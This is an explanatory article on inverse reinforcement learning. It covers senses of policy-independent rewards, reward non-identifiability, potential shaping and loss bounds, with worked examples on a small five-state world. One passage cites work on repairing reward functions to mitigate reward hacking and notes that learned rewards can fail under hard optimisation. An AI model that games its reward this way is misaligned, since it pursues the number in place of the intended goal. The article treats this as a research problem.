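# Policy-independent reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning

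## What is a policy-independent reward function?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from records of an agent's behaviour, such as a person's driving. The reward function assigns a number to each step, so that collecting a high total amounts to achieving the agent's goal. Engineers can then train a new agent to collect that reward, or use the numbers to rank candidates that another system proposes. Both uses separate the reward from the agents that helped produce it, so it matters whether the reward still depends on a particular agent's policy, which is its way of acting. A reward function without this dependence is called policy-independent. The term and its near-synonyms have at least three senses, and a reward can be policy-independent in one sense but not in another.

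### States, actions and returns

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, and Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives its standard form. At each time step, the agent observes a state and selects an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The dynamics are the probabilities of moving from one state to the next given each action, and the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s.

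The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards it receives. Many problems discount future rewards, so a reward k steps away counts γ^k times as much as the same reward now, for some γ between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the process never stops. If every episode ends, γ can equal 1, and the return is a plain sum.

Take a small world with five states, no discounting, and rewards that the agent receives on arrival:

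| From | Action | Arrives at | Reward on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | left | A | 0 |
| S | right | B | 3 |
| A | go | TA (end) | 10 |
| B | go | TB (end) | 0 |

The only real choice is at S. Going right gives a larger immediate reward (3 rather than 0), but going left eventually yields 10, the highest return available.

Three further quantities describe the returns an agent can expect when it follows a given policy π. The value V_π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. The Q-function Q_π(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and following π from then on. The advantage is A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s). If an agent tosses a fair coin at S, then V(S) = 6.5, so going left has an advantage of 3.5 and going right an advantage of −3.5. If the agent always goes left, then V(S) = 10 and the advantage of going right falls to −7.

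The value of S thus changes with the policy, while the reward for arriving at B is 3 under every policy. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, because it defines the task and must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. They define values relative to ways of acting. A reward that comes with the problem is therefore policy-independent from the start. Policy-independence only becomes an interesting question when somebody learns the reward from behaviour, since all behaviour comes from some policy.

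### Why infer a reward at all?

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define IRL as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Behavioural cloning, by contrast, copies the behaviour without inferring a reward. Ng and Russell prefer to learn the reward because they consider it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). IRL is also useful in practice because people can easily demonstrate tasks, such as walking or driving, whose reward they would struggle to write down (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

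A reward function can remain useful when a change in the environment makes a learned policy fail. Suppose the exits in the small world are swapped, so that "go" now leads from A to TB and from B to TA. A copy of the old policy still goes left and earns 0. An agent that knows the rewards can plan again, go right, and earn 13. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), following Stuart Russell, argues that even a much smaller change, such as a different level of noise in the dynamics, can be enough to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies.

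Experiments support this, but only for some learned rewards. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) shrank and disabled two front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. The policy learned with the intact body scored −58.8 in the altered one. A new policy trained on a learned reward scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward. That learned reward had a deliberately restricted form, and policies trained on the less restricted rewards in the same comparison did not move the ant forwards.

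A reward is reusable only if it is the right one, and demonstrations seldom identify it. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which a cloned policy behaves more or less meaninglessly in a new environment. Planning with an arbitrary reward that fits the demonstrations does little better, producing a policy that bears almost no relation to the demonstrator's. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) connect this difficulty to an old criticism in economics by Robert Lucas. Rewards that match observed behavior are enough to imitate agents in their current circumstances, but predicting what they will do once circumstances change may require the specific rewards they face.

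### The soft-optimal policy

An agent that simply maximises return makes a poor source of evidence. It will typically use one action in each state, and its choice does not vary smoothly with the reward, so its behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. Much of IRL therefore assumes a slightly different demonstrator, one that maximises return plus a bonus for keeping its options open:

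expected sum over t of γ^t · [ r(s_t, a_t) + λ · H(π(·|s_t)) ]

Here H is the entropy of the action probabilities, H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The temperature λ sets the weight of the bonus. Gleave and Toyer explain that the bonus is useful for modelling people because it lets the algorithm treat a demonstrator's lapses as random mistakes, which it could not explain if it assumed strict optimality.

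The policy that maximises this objective is the soft-optimal policy, and a short calculation gives its form. Let Q(s, a) now stand for the expected reward of taking a in s plus the discounted soft value of the next state, where the soft value is

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

and define

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

These probabilities sum to one because of the way V is built. Now let the agent consider any other distribution m over the actions in s. What it stands to gain is Σ_a m(a)·[Q(s, a) − λ log m(a)]. Replace Q(s, a) by V(s) + λ log π(a|s), which is the definition of π rearranged, and the expression becomes

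V(s) − λ Σ_a m(a) log(m(a)/π(a|s)).

The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between m and π. It is zero when m equals π and positive otherwise, so π is the best choice and the only best choice. Taking logarithms of its definition gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The right-hand side is the advantage. At temperature 1, then, the log-probability of an action under the soft-optimal policy equals its advantage:

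log π(a|s) = A(s, a).

Cao and colleagues derive the general relation for discounted problems that never end. Gleave and Toyer derive it for problems with a finite number of steps, which can be solved backwards from the last step and need no discounting. The small world above is a problem of this kind. A and B each offer a single action, so the entropy there is zero, and V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 0. At S, Q is 10 for left and 3 for right, and at temperature 1 the soft value is log(e^10 + e^3), or about 10.0009. The agent goes left with probability 0.9991 and right with probability 0.0009. The logarithm of the probability of going right is −7.0009, which is Q for right minus the soft value, or 3 − 10.0009. A temperature of 7 would raise the probability of going right to about 27%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of going left approaches 1.

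The "advantage" in the identity is a soft advantage, which includes future entropy bonuses. It is never positive, because a probability cannot exceed one. More important for IRL, the −7 is not in the table of payments. It measures how everything that follows from going right compares with everything that follows from the agent's options at S. A complete record of the demonstrator's choices yields advantages. The hard part is recovering the payments from them, which Cao and colleagues describe as disentangling immediate rewards from future ones.

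### Three senses of "policy-independent"

In the *formula sense*, a reward is policy-independent if computing it does not use any policy's probabilities, rollouts or visit frequencies. The payments in the table meet this definition, but the entropy bonus does not because it contains log π.

In the *frozen sense*, a reward is policy-independent if it stays fixed after training, so a given step receives the same number no matter which agent takes it or how that agent changes.

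The *outcome sense* is more demanding. Any learner that fully optimises the reward must end up behaving optimally for the demonstrator's actual goal. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give the corresponding standard for a reward learned to produce an optimal policy. It need not equal the true reward, as long as the two have the same optimal policies.

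People who want to reuse a reward usually need the outcome sense, and neither of the others guarantees it. The simplest counterexample is a reward of zero for every step. It contains no policy and never changes, yet in the small world it makes going right for a return of 3 as good as going left for 10. With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy chooses left or right with equal probability. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) lists constant rewards among the trivial solutions of IRL. They do solve the problem as it is often stated, which requires only that the demonstrator be optimal under the inferred reward. The outcome sense requires the converse, that whatever is optimal under the inferred reward also be optimal for the demonstrator's goal.

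Constant rewards also occur in practice. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy together with a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's own behaviour, and rewards the policy for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as demonstrations. Once the policy imitates the demonstrations perfectly, the optimal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, as Fu and colleagues note. Under one common reward formula, −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output, every step then earns about 0.69. A new learner trained with a frozen copy of this discriminator would therefore receive the same reward at every step, whatever it did.

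Real discriminators seldom reach this ideal. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) describes what can go wrong. In its last iterations, the discriminator trains against a policy that is already good, and because it is a neural network, it may forget how to recognise bad ones. A new policy, which starts out acting at random, can then receive the wrong rewards. The paper calls such a reward "policy-dependent" although no policy appears in its formula, which shows how loosely the term is used.

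The most direct test is to freeze a learned reward and train a new policy on it from scratch. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran this test on rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of behaviours, not from demonstrations. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied how long the original policy trained while the reward was being learned, with ten reward-learning runs per setting and five new policies for each. When the original policy trained for longer, it performed better, but new policies trained on the resulting reward performed worse. They suggest that the data came to consist almost entirely of good behaviour, which left the reward unreliable for the behaviour of a policy that has just started training.

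That result does not quite show that the learned reward was at fault, because a learner may fail to reach a good optimum. A second experiment rules out this explanation. In a small world of two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one, McKinney and colleagues computed the soft-optimal policy for each frozen reward directly, without training a new agent. Some of these policies beat the original, but almost as many did substantially worse, with true returns near zero, so in those cases the optimum itself was wrong. The network had assigned spuriously high rewards to places the original policy rarely visited. Averaging five networks removed the problem in this world.

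Retraining can succeed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports near-optimal results for new policies trained on frozen rewards that human feedback had helped to correct, in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic management. But in the glucose task, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for substantially longer than the policies used during the repair. A reward can look sound until a policy optimises it hard, so the definition of the outcome sense has to refer to full optimisation.

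A reward function can also be policy-independent in the outcome sense but not in the formula sense. For example, the reward for each action could be the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of taking it, which is −0.0009 for left, −7.0009 for right and 0 for "go". This formula contains the demonstrator's policy, but a learner that maximises the reward still goes left, and with the entropy bonus at temperature 1 it reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly.

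### Independence from the dynamics

That last reward also shows why independence from the policy and independence from the environment need separate names. If the exits are swapped again, the log-probabilities stay fixed and are still higher for going left, so every learner that optimises them now earns 0 when 13 is available. The fault lies in the reward, which encodes where A and B used to lead, and not in the learner. The entropy bonus, by contrast, changes whenever the policy does but contains no information about the dynamics.

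Formal definitions of transfer accordingly vary the dynamics. Fu and colleagues call a reward "disentangled" for a set of dynamics if, under each of them, it has the same optimal policy as the true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow for error, calling a reward ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if, under each of them, its optimal policy performs within ε of the best possible on the demonstrator's true reward. The outcome sense of policy independence concerns a single environment, and extending it to many is difficult. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that within their framework a guarantee for arbitrary new dynamics or a new discount factor is impossible, while a guarantee for new starting states is trivial. One cause of the difficulty is potential shaping, which changes a reward without changing its optimal policies.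 Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to achieve transfer by choosing which dynamics to collect demonstrations under.

A reward's independence from the policy is easy to confuse with its invariance to the dynamics. In *Your Reward Function for RL is Your Best PRM for Search*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) learn a reward for the reasoning steps of language models and call it "actor-independent". They write that it is "theoretically invariant to environmental dynamics" and can therefore be used with other datasets and other policy models. But invariance to dynamics concerns where actions lead, and using a new policy model changes who acts.

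## Why does optimal behaviour fit many different rewards?

Suppose an observer watches the demonstrator in the small world go left every time. The observer knows the dynamics and that the demonstrator maximises its return, but does not know the rewards. The behaviour is consistent with the true rewards, with a reward of zero for every step, which makes all actions equally good, and with a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for everything else. Watching for longer will not help the observer tell these apart, because going left is optimal under all three.

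In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy, and they characterise the whole set of rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. Later work, including *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, calls it the feasible set. For rewards that depend only on the state, the characterisation is short. Write the reward as a vector R with one entry per state. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and P_a the matrix for an agent that always takes action a. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a, all entries of this vector are at least zero:

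(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(−1) R ≥ 0

The product (I − γP_π)^(−1) R gives the discounted reward that the policy collects from each state onwards. Multiplying it by P_π − P_a gives the difference in this reward between the states the policy leads to and those action a leads to, so the condition means that no deviation leads to better states. If every entry of R is the same number c, every entry of the product is c/(1 − γ). The difference is then zero, and the condition holds for every policy.

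Ng and Russell deal with degeneracy by preferring rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from its alternatives, but this rule for choosing a reward adds no evidence. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a constant reward still fits however many environments the agent is observed in. An algorithm also can't be guaranteed to recognise an indifferent agent, since such an agent may do anything, including exactly what an agent with a goal would do.

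A soft-optimal demonstrator reveals more about its reward. In the small world, an indifferent agent with an entropy bonus would go left half the time, so a demonstrator that goes left with probability 0.9991 cannot have a reward of zero. But a large family of other rewards still fits its behaviour, and the simplest way to generate them comes from a different problem, helping a learner without misleading it.

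### Potential shaping

Engineers often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, and this can backfire. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, recounts a case from 1998 in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards its goal but did not punish it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s'

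F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Without discounting, an agent now gains nothing by riding in a circle, because it loses as much moving away from the goal as it gains moving toward it.

The proof that shaping preserves optimal policies takes a few lines. The optimal Q-function satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_a' Q(s', a') ].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the expectation:

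Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max_a' (Q(s', a') − Φ(s')) ].

This is the original equation with Q − Φ in place of Q and r + F in place of r, so Q − Φ is the optimal Q-function of the shaped problem. In each state, shaping lowers the Q-value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Shaping also lowers the value of every other policy by Φ(s), so advantages do not change, and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

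Without discounting, the shaping rewards in an episode add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If two end states had different potentials, the agent would have a new reason to finish in one rather than the other, so the usual convention gives all end states a potential of zero.

We can shape the small world by using each state's optimal value as its potential: 10 for S and A, and 0 for B and the end states. Going right, for example, then gives a shaped reward of 3 + 0 − 10 = −7. The last column of the table instead uses an arbitrary potential, with −20 for A, 50 for B and 0 elsewhere.

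| Step | Original reward | Shaped with optimal values | Shaped with arbitrary potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, left | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| S, right | 3 | −7 | 53 |
| A, go | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| B, go | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| Total for going left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total for going right | 3 | −7 | 3 |

Going left earns 7 more in total under each of these rewards. With the optimal values as potential, the agent does not need to look ahead, because the right action gives a reward of 0 and the wrong one immediately gives −7. Klassen notes that this would make learning easy. Nobody knows the optimal values before solving the problem, but Ng, Harada and Russell built potentials from rough estimates, such as the distance to the goal, and found that learning took substantially less time. The arbitrary potential does the reverse, making the worse action look rewarding at first and delaying the penalty. A learner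 that plans over the whole episode chooses the same actions under any of these rewards, but someone who reads the entries to find out whether the demonstrator likes arriving at B would get three different answers.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour without further assumptions about the environment. If the environment is known and fixed, more changes preserve it.

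### All the rewards behind a soft-optimal policy

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, Cao and colleagues describe the set of possible rewards exactly. Writing out Q in the identity λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')].

An observer who knew V could read off the reward. But the policy puts no constraint on V. Take any function v of the state and define

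r_v(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')].

The claim is that π is the soft-optimal policy for r_v, and that v is its soft value. To check this, suppose that the next states do have the values v. Then Q(s, a) = r_v(s, a) + γ E[v(s')] = λ log π(a|s) + v(s), and the soft value of s is

λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to one. So v satisfies the equation that defines the soft value, and when γ is below 1 that equation has only one solution. The soft-optimal policy is exp((Q − v)/λ), which is π. Every reward that explains the policy therefore has the form r_v, and every r_v explains it.

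The last two terms of r_v are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the possible next states. If v is a constant c, they add (1 − γ)c to every step, so adding a constant to the reward is a special case of this shaping. Multiplying the reward by a constant is not a special case if the observer knows the temperature λ. If λ is unknown, doubling both λ and v doubles the reward without changing the policy.

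Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so n numbers are missing. The small world has four reward numbers and one independent probability, that of going left at S. The three missing numbers are v(S), v(A) and v(B). The end states add no more because the same formula holds for problems with a fixed number of steps, with a final value of zero, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states.

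Economists proved the equivalent result earlier for dynamic discrete choice, a family of models of how people and firms make decisions over time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) credits the 2002 proof to Magnac and Thesmar. In these models, choices vary because of random shocks to the agent's payoffs that the analyst cannot see, rather than because of an entropy bonus. Kang proves that the two explanations give the same choice probabilities if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution.

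The simplest choice of v is zero everywhere, which leaves r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s). So the demonstrator's own log-policy, the earlier example of a reward that contains a policy, belongs to the family. In the small world it almost equals the original reward shaped with the optimal values. The two differ by only 0.0009 at S, because the soft value of S is 10.0009, not 10. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds the whole set of compatible rewards by adding shaping terms to the log-policy, then picks one by a least-squares criterion.

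The log-policy, used as a reward, explains the demonstrations perfectly, but behavioural cloning produces it without inferring rewards. IRL can only improve on this by choosing a better v, and the demonstrations contain no information about which v is right.

The choice of v must come from another source, such as a restriction on the form of the reward or demonstrations from other environments. Economists often treat the payoff of one action in each state as known. In John Rust's classic study of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine. This method gives the true reward only if the assumed payoffs are correct. In the small world, setting the reward to 0 for "right" and for both "go" steps forces v(A) = v(B) = 0 and v(S) = 7.0009, which makes the reward for "left" exactly 7. This reward fits the demonstrations perfectly but is wrong, because the money is actually at the end of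 the path and going left pays nothing.

### Ambiguities beyond shaping

So far the reward in the formula depends only on the state and the action. Skalse and colleagues also let it depend on the next state, which adds a kind of freedom they call S'-redistribution. Suppose that going right leads to B only half the time, and otherwise to a new state C where nothing further happens. A demonstrator who receives a reward of 3 on arriving at either state behaves exactly like one who receives 103 at B and −97 at C, because the expected reward for going right is 3 in both cases and the demonstrator cannot choose where it lands. S'-redistribution also allows the reward for an impossible transition to take any value, because that reward does not affect the expectation.

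How much ambiguity remains depends on what the observer sees. Skalse and colleagues work this out for several kinds of evidence, always assuming unlimited data:

| What the observer knows | What can still vary in the reward |
|---|---|
| The optimal Q-function, ordinary or soft | redistribution between next states |
| The soft-optimal policy in every state | redistribution and potential shaping |
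| Episodes from a soft-optimal policy | redistribution, potential shaping, and any reward on transitions that the agent can never reach |
| Every optimal action in every state | any change that keeps exactly those actions optimal |
| Episodes from an optimal policy that uses all optimal actions | any change that keeps those actions optimal in the states the policy visits |

A similar result holds when states and actions are continuous. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, a soft-optimal demonstrator's reward is identifiable up to shaping and changes to the reward on events that the demonstrator produces with probability zero.

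Reward changes that keep the same actions optimal are much less restricted than shaping. Any function ψ of the state can be the new optimal value, as long as the rewards are chosen so that the expected value of the reward plus γψ(s') equals ψ(s) for each optimal action and is less than ψ(s) for every other action. The shortfall can be any positive amount, because a strictly optimal demonstrator never shows how bad the actions it rejects are.

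The reward can vary even more in states that an optimal policy never visits, though not without limit. A demonstrator that always goes left never reaches B, so the reward for "go" at B could be 1,000. But the reward for going right would then have to be less than −990, or the demonstrator would have gone right. Skalse and colleagues say that rewards at the border of the visited region must compensate for the rewards beyond it.

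### When the ambiguity is harmless

According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity about the reward doesn't matter for a given purpose if every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same result. Here, the purpose is to find an optimal policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place, with the same discount factor.

Soft-optimal demonstrations satisfy the outcome sense of policy-independence because all the rewards that fit them rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Rewards that fit the same soft-optimal policy can differ only by shaping and redistribution.

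Strictly optimal demonstrations rule out constant rewards only if the demonstrator sometimes takes every optimal action. The observer can then conclude that any action the demonstrator never takes is worse. If the demonstrator may break ties in any way, it might never go right even when going right is just as good. Constant rewards then fit the demonstrations again, and a learner trained on one may do anything.

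A reward can preserve the optimal policy but rank the other policies wrongly. Suppose S had a third action that earned 9 in total. A reward of 1 for going left, 0 for going right and −1 for the third action keeps left optimal, but it ranks going right, which earns 3, above the third action. This matters for a learner that never quite reaches the optimum, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge in suggesting that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order. When the evidence consists of episodes, there is also no guarantee that the reward will lead to optimal behaviour for a new learner that starts in a state the demonstrator never visited.

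Even shaping can be harmful if the discount factor changes. Suppose the agent in the small world now discounts the second step by a factor of 0.2. Under the original reward, going left is now worth 2 and going right is worth 3, so the agent should go right. But the reward shaped with the old optimal values still gives 0 for left and −7 for right, so an agent trained on it still goes left.

Redistributed rewards can lead to different behaviour when the dynamics change. If going right always led to B, the demonstrator who receives 103 there would go right and the one who receives 3 would still go left, though no one could have told them apart by observing them in the old environment. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the transition probabilities change, for any choice of expected values under the new probabilities, some reward has those values and still fits the old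 evidence. The result requires that the reward be allowed to vary with the next state.

Shaping can still work under new dynamics, but only if the reward depends on where each step leads. If we swap the exits of the small world again and apply the shaping rule with the old potentials to the new steps, the reward for "go" is −10 at A and 10 at B. Going right then yields 3 and going left yields −10, the same difference of 13 as under the true rewards. A reward stored as one number per state and action keeps 0 for both "go" steps, and it fails just as the log-probabilities did. Demonstrations in the old world can supply those two zeros, but not the −10 and the 10, because none of them includes a step from A to TB or from B to TA.

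## What guarantees that inverse reinforcement learning recovers an optimal policy?

Anyone who trains a new learner in the demonstrator's own environment needs policy-independence in the outcome sense, which means that any policy optimal for the learned reward is also optimal for the true one. IRL algorithms usually aim only to make the demonstrator's policy optimal under the learned reward. Even a reward of zero everywhere achieves this, because every policy is optimal under it.

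Both conditions can also hold approximately, so each can be measured as a loss. The demonstrator's loss is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible score under the learned reward. The learner's loss is how far a policy that is optimal for the learned reward falls short of the best possible score under the true reward. An algorithm can make the demonstrator's loss small using demonstrations alone. Computing the learner's loss requires knowing the true reward, so a guarantee has to bound the learner's loss in terms of the demonstrator's loss.

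### Why a unique optimum matters

If the learned reward has exactly one optimal policy and the demonstrator's loss is zero, that policy must be the demonstrator's. A learner that finds this policy also has zero loss, because the demonstrator is assumed to be optimal for the true reward. If the learned reward has more than one optimal policy, the argument fails because the learner may find one that differs from the demonstrator's.

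With finite data, the demonstrator's loss is small but rarely zero, so a unique optimum alone does not guarantee that the learner recovers an optimal policy. For example, if the learned reward is −0.001 for going left and 0 for everything else, the unique optimum is to go right, and a demonstrator who always goes left falls short of it by only 0.001. But the learner then goes right and earns a true reward of 3 instead of 10.

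An entropy bonus gives every reward a unique optimum and also removes this near-tie. With the bonus at temperature 1, the optimal policy for the same learned reward goes left almost exactly half the time. The demonstrator, who goes left with probability 0.9991, gives up nearly all of the available entropy and has a loss of 0.69. An algorithm that looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's loss is small would reject this one.

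*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an exact formula for such losses. Let P_π be the probability distribution over whole episodes under a policy π, and P_r the distribution under the soft-optimal policy for a reward r. Then, at temperature λ,

loss of π under r = λ · KL(P_π ‖ P_r)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Write P_E for the demonstrator's episodes and P_L for those of the learner that is soft-optimal for the learned reward. The demonstrator's loss is λ · KL(P_E ‖ P_L), and the learner's loss is λ · KL(P_L ‖ P_E). The two losses are the same divergence taken in opposite directions, and it is not symmetric.

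For example, a learned reward of 2.2 for going left and 0 for everything else produces a learner that goes left 90% of the time. The demonstrator's loss is 0.10 and the learner's loss is 0.38. If the true reward at TA is 73 instead of 10, the demonstrator almost never goes right. The demonstrator's loss under the same learned reward hardly changes, but the learner's loss rises to 6.7. Demonstrations from someone who almost never makes a mistake contain little information about how bad the mistake would be.

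Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the learner's loss in general, for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions. Let d(r, r') be the distance between two rewards after potential shaping has brought them as close together as possible. Their Lemma 3.6 states that

(σ/2) · d(r, r')² ≤ loss under r' of the soft-optimal policy for r ≤ (1/(2η)) · d(r, r')²

for positive constants σ and η that depend on the problem. The lemma has to be used twice. First let r be the true reward and r' the learned one. The middle term is then the demonstrator's loss, and if it is at most ε, the left inequality gives d² ≤ 2ε/σ. Then swap the two rewards. The middle term becomes the learner's loss, and the right inequality gives

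learner's loss ≤ ε/(ησ).

A small enough demonstrator's loss guarantees a small learner's loss, but the required loss can be extremely small. For the usual entropy bonus, the formula for 1/σ grows exponentially with the size of the rewards and with 1/(1 − γ), the effective number of steps, and it grows faster at lower temperatures. In a world with two states, two actions, a uniform starting distribution, a discount factor of 0.9, temperature 1 and rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the published constants give a factor 1/(ησ) of about 6 × 10^17. Replacing the usual entropy with Tsallis entropy, another measure of randomness, removes the exponential growth and lowers the factor to about 9 × 10^11, which is still too large to be useful in practice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that these are worst-case conditions and leave open when the constants can be improved.

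A learner needs the entropy bonus to infer the reward, but not afterwards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, with or without a bonus, a policy that is optimal for one reward loses at most 2m in return, relative to the best policy, under another. Here m is the largest difference between the two rewards' entries after the best possible shaping, and returns are multiplied by 1 − γ. Without a bonus, a small loss does not bound the difference between the rewards.

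A learner that drops the bonus can do better than the demonstrator. At temperature 7, the demonstrator in the small world goes left 73% of the time and earns 8.12 on average. If the observer recovers the demonstrator's reward up to shaping, a learner that maximises that reward alone always goes left and earns 10.

### Matching features instead of finding the reward

An algorithm can also guarantee good performance without identifying the reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known state features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where the weights w are unknown. In driving, the features might record which lane the car is in or whether it has collided. The expected return of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the vector of feature expectations, meaning the expected discounted total of each feature under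 π.

Suppose the feature expectations of a policy differ from the demonstrator's by at most ε in total, adding up the absolute differences, and that no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value. Then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π_E)| ≤ max_i |w_i| · Σ_i |μ_i(π) − μ_i(π_E)| ≤ ε.

This holds for every allowed w, so the policy earns within ε of what the demonstrator earns, whatever the true weights are. The algorithm repeatedly guesses weights under which the demonstrator outperforms all the policies found so far by as much as possible, then computes an optimal policy for those weights. Abbeel and Ng prove that it stops after a small number of iterations with performance close to the demonstrator's, even though it may never recover the true reward. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the number of demonstrations required grows with the number of features and does not depend on the number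 of states or the complexity of the demonstrator's policy.

In 2007, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire recast the problem as a game in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses the reward weights that make it perform worst relative to the demonstrator. If the true weights are among those the second player can choose, a policy that does well under the worst weights also does well under the true ones.

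These guarantees cover the policy that the algorithm returns, but the reward it used to find that policy may be useless for training another learner. Suppose the features in the small world count arrivals at B and at TA, and the demonstrator goes left 73% of the time. A policy that does the same matches the features exactly and earns 8.12, as the demonstrator does. But without an entropy bonus, this mixed policy is optimal only for rewards that make the two routes equally good. A new learner trained on such a reward could always go right and earn 3. Feature matching therefore solves the imitation problem but doesn't bound the loss of a new learner that reuses the reward.

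### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed, combines feature matching with a unique optimum. It assumes that the demonstrator is soft-optimal for some reward r_θ with adjustable parameters θ, and looks for the parameters that make the demonstrations most probable. The derivation is shortest for episodes that end, with no discounting and deterministic dynamics. The log-probability of the actions in one demonstration is

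Σ_t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) = (1/λ) Σ_t [Q_θ(s_t, a_t) − V_θ(s_t)].

Since Q_θ(s_t, a_t) = r_θ(s_t, a_t) + V_θ(s_{t+1}), each soft value except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, and what remains is

(1/λ) [Σ_t r_θ(s_t, a_t) − V_θ(s_0)].

The first term is the return of the demonstration under the current reward. The second is the soft value of the starting state, which rises whenever any route becomes more rewarding. Adding the same amount to every route therefore raises both terms equally and leaves the likelihood unchanged. The likelihood improves only if the demonstrated behaviour becomes more rewarding relative to the alternatives.

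To find the gradient, differentiate V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/λ). The result is ∇V(s) = Σ_a π_θ(a|s) ∇Q(s, a), an average over the actions that the soft-optimal policy would take. Each ∇Q is in turn ∇r plus ∇V at the next state. Repeating the substitution until the episode ends turns ∇V(s_0) into the expected sum of ∇r_θ along an episode of the current soft-optimal policy. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient is

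(1/λ) [average of Σ_t ∇r_θ in the demonstrations − expected Σ_t ∇r_θ under π_θ].

The gradient of the log-likelihood subtracts the model's expected ∇r_θ from the demonstrator's. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇r_θ is the feature vector, so the gradient is zero exactly when the model's feature expectations match the demonstrator's. Gleave and Toyer show that, for such rewards, maximising the likelihood is the dual of finding the most random policy with the demonstrator's feature expectations.

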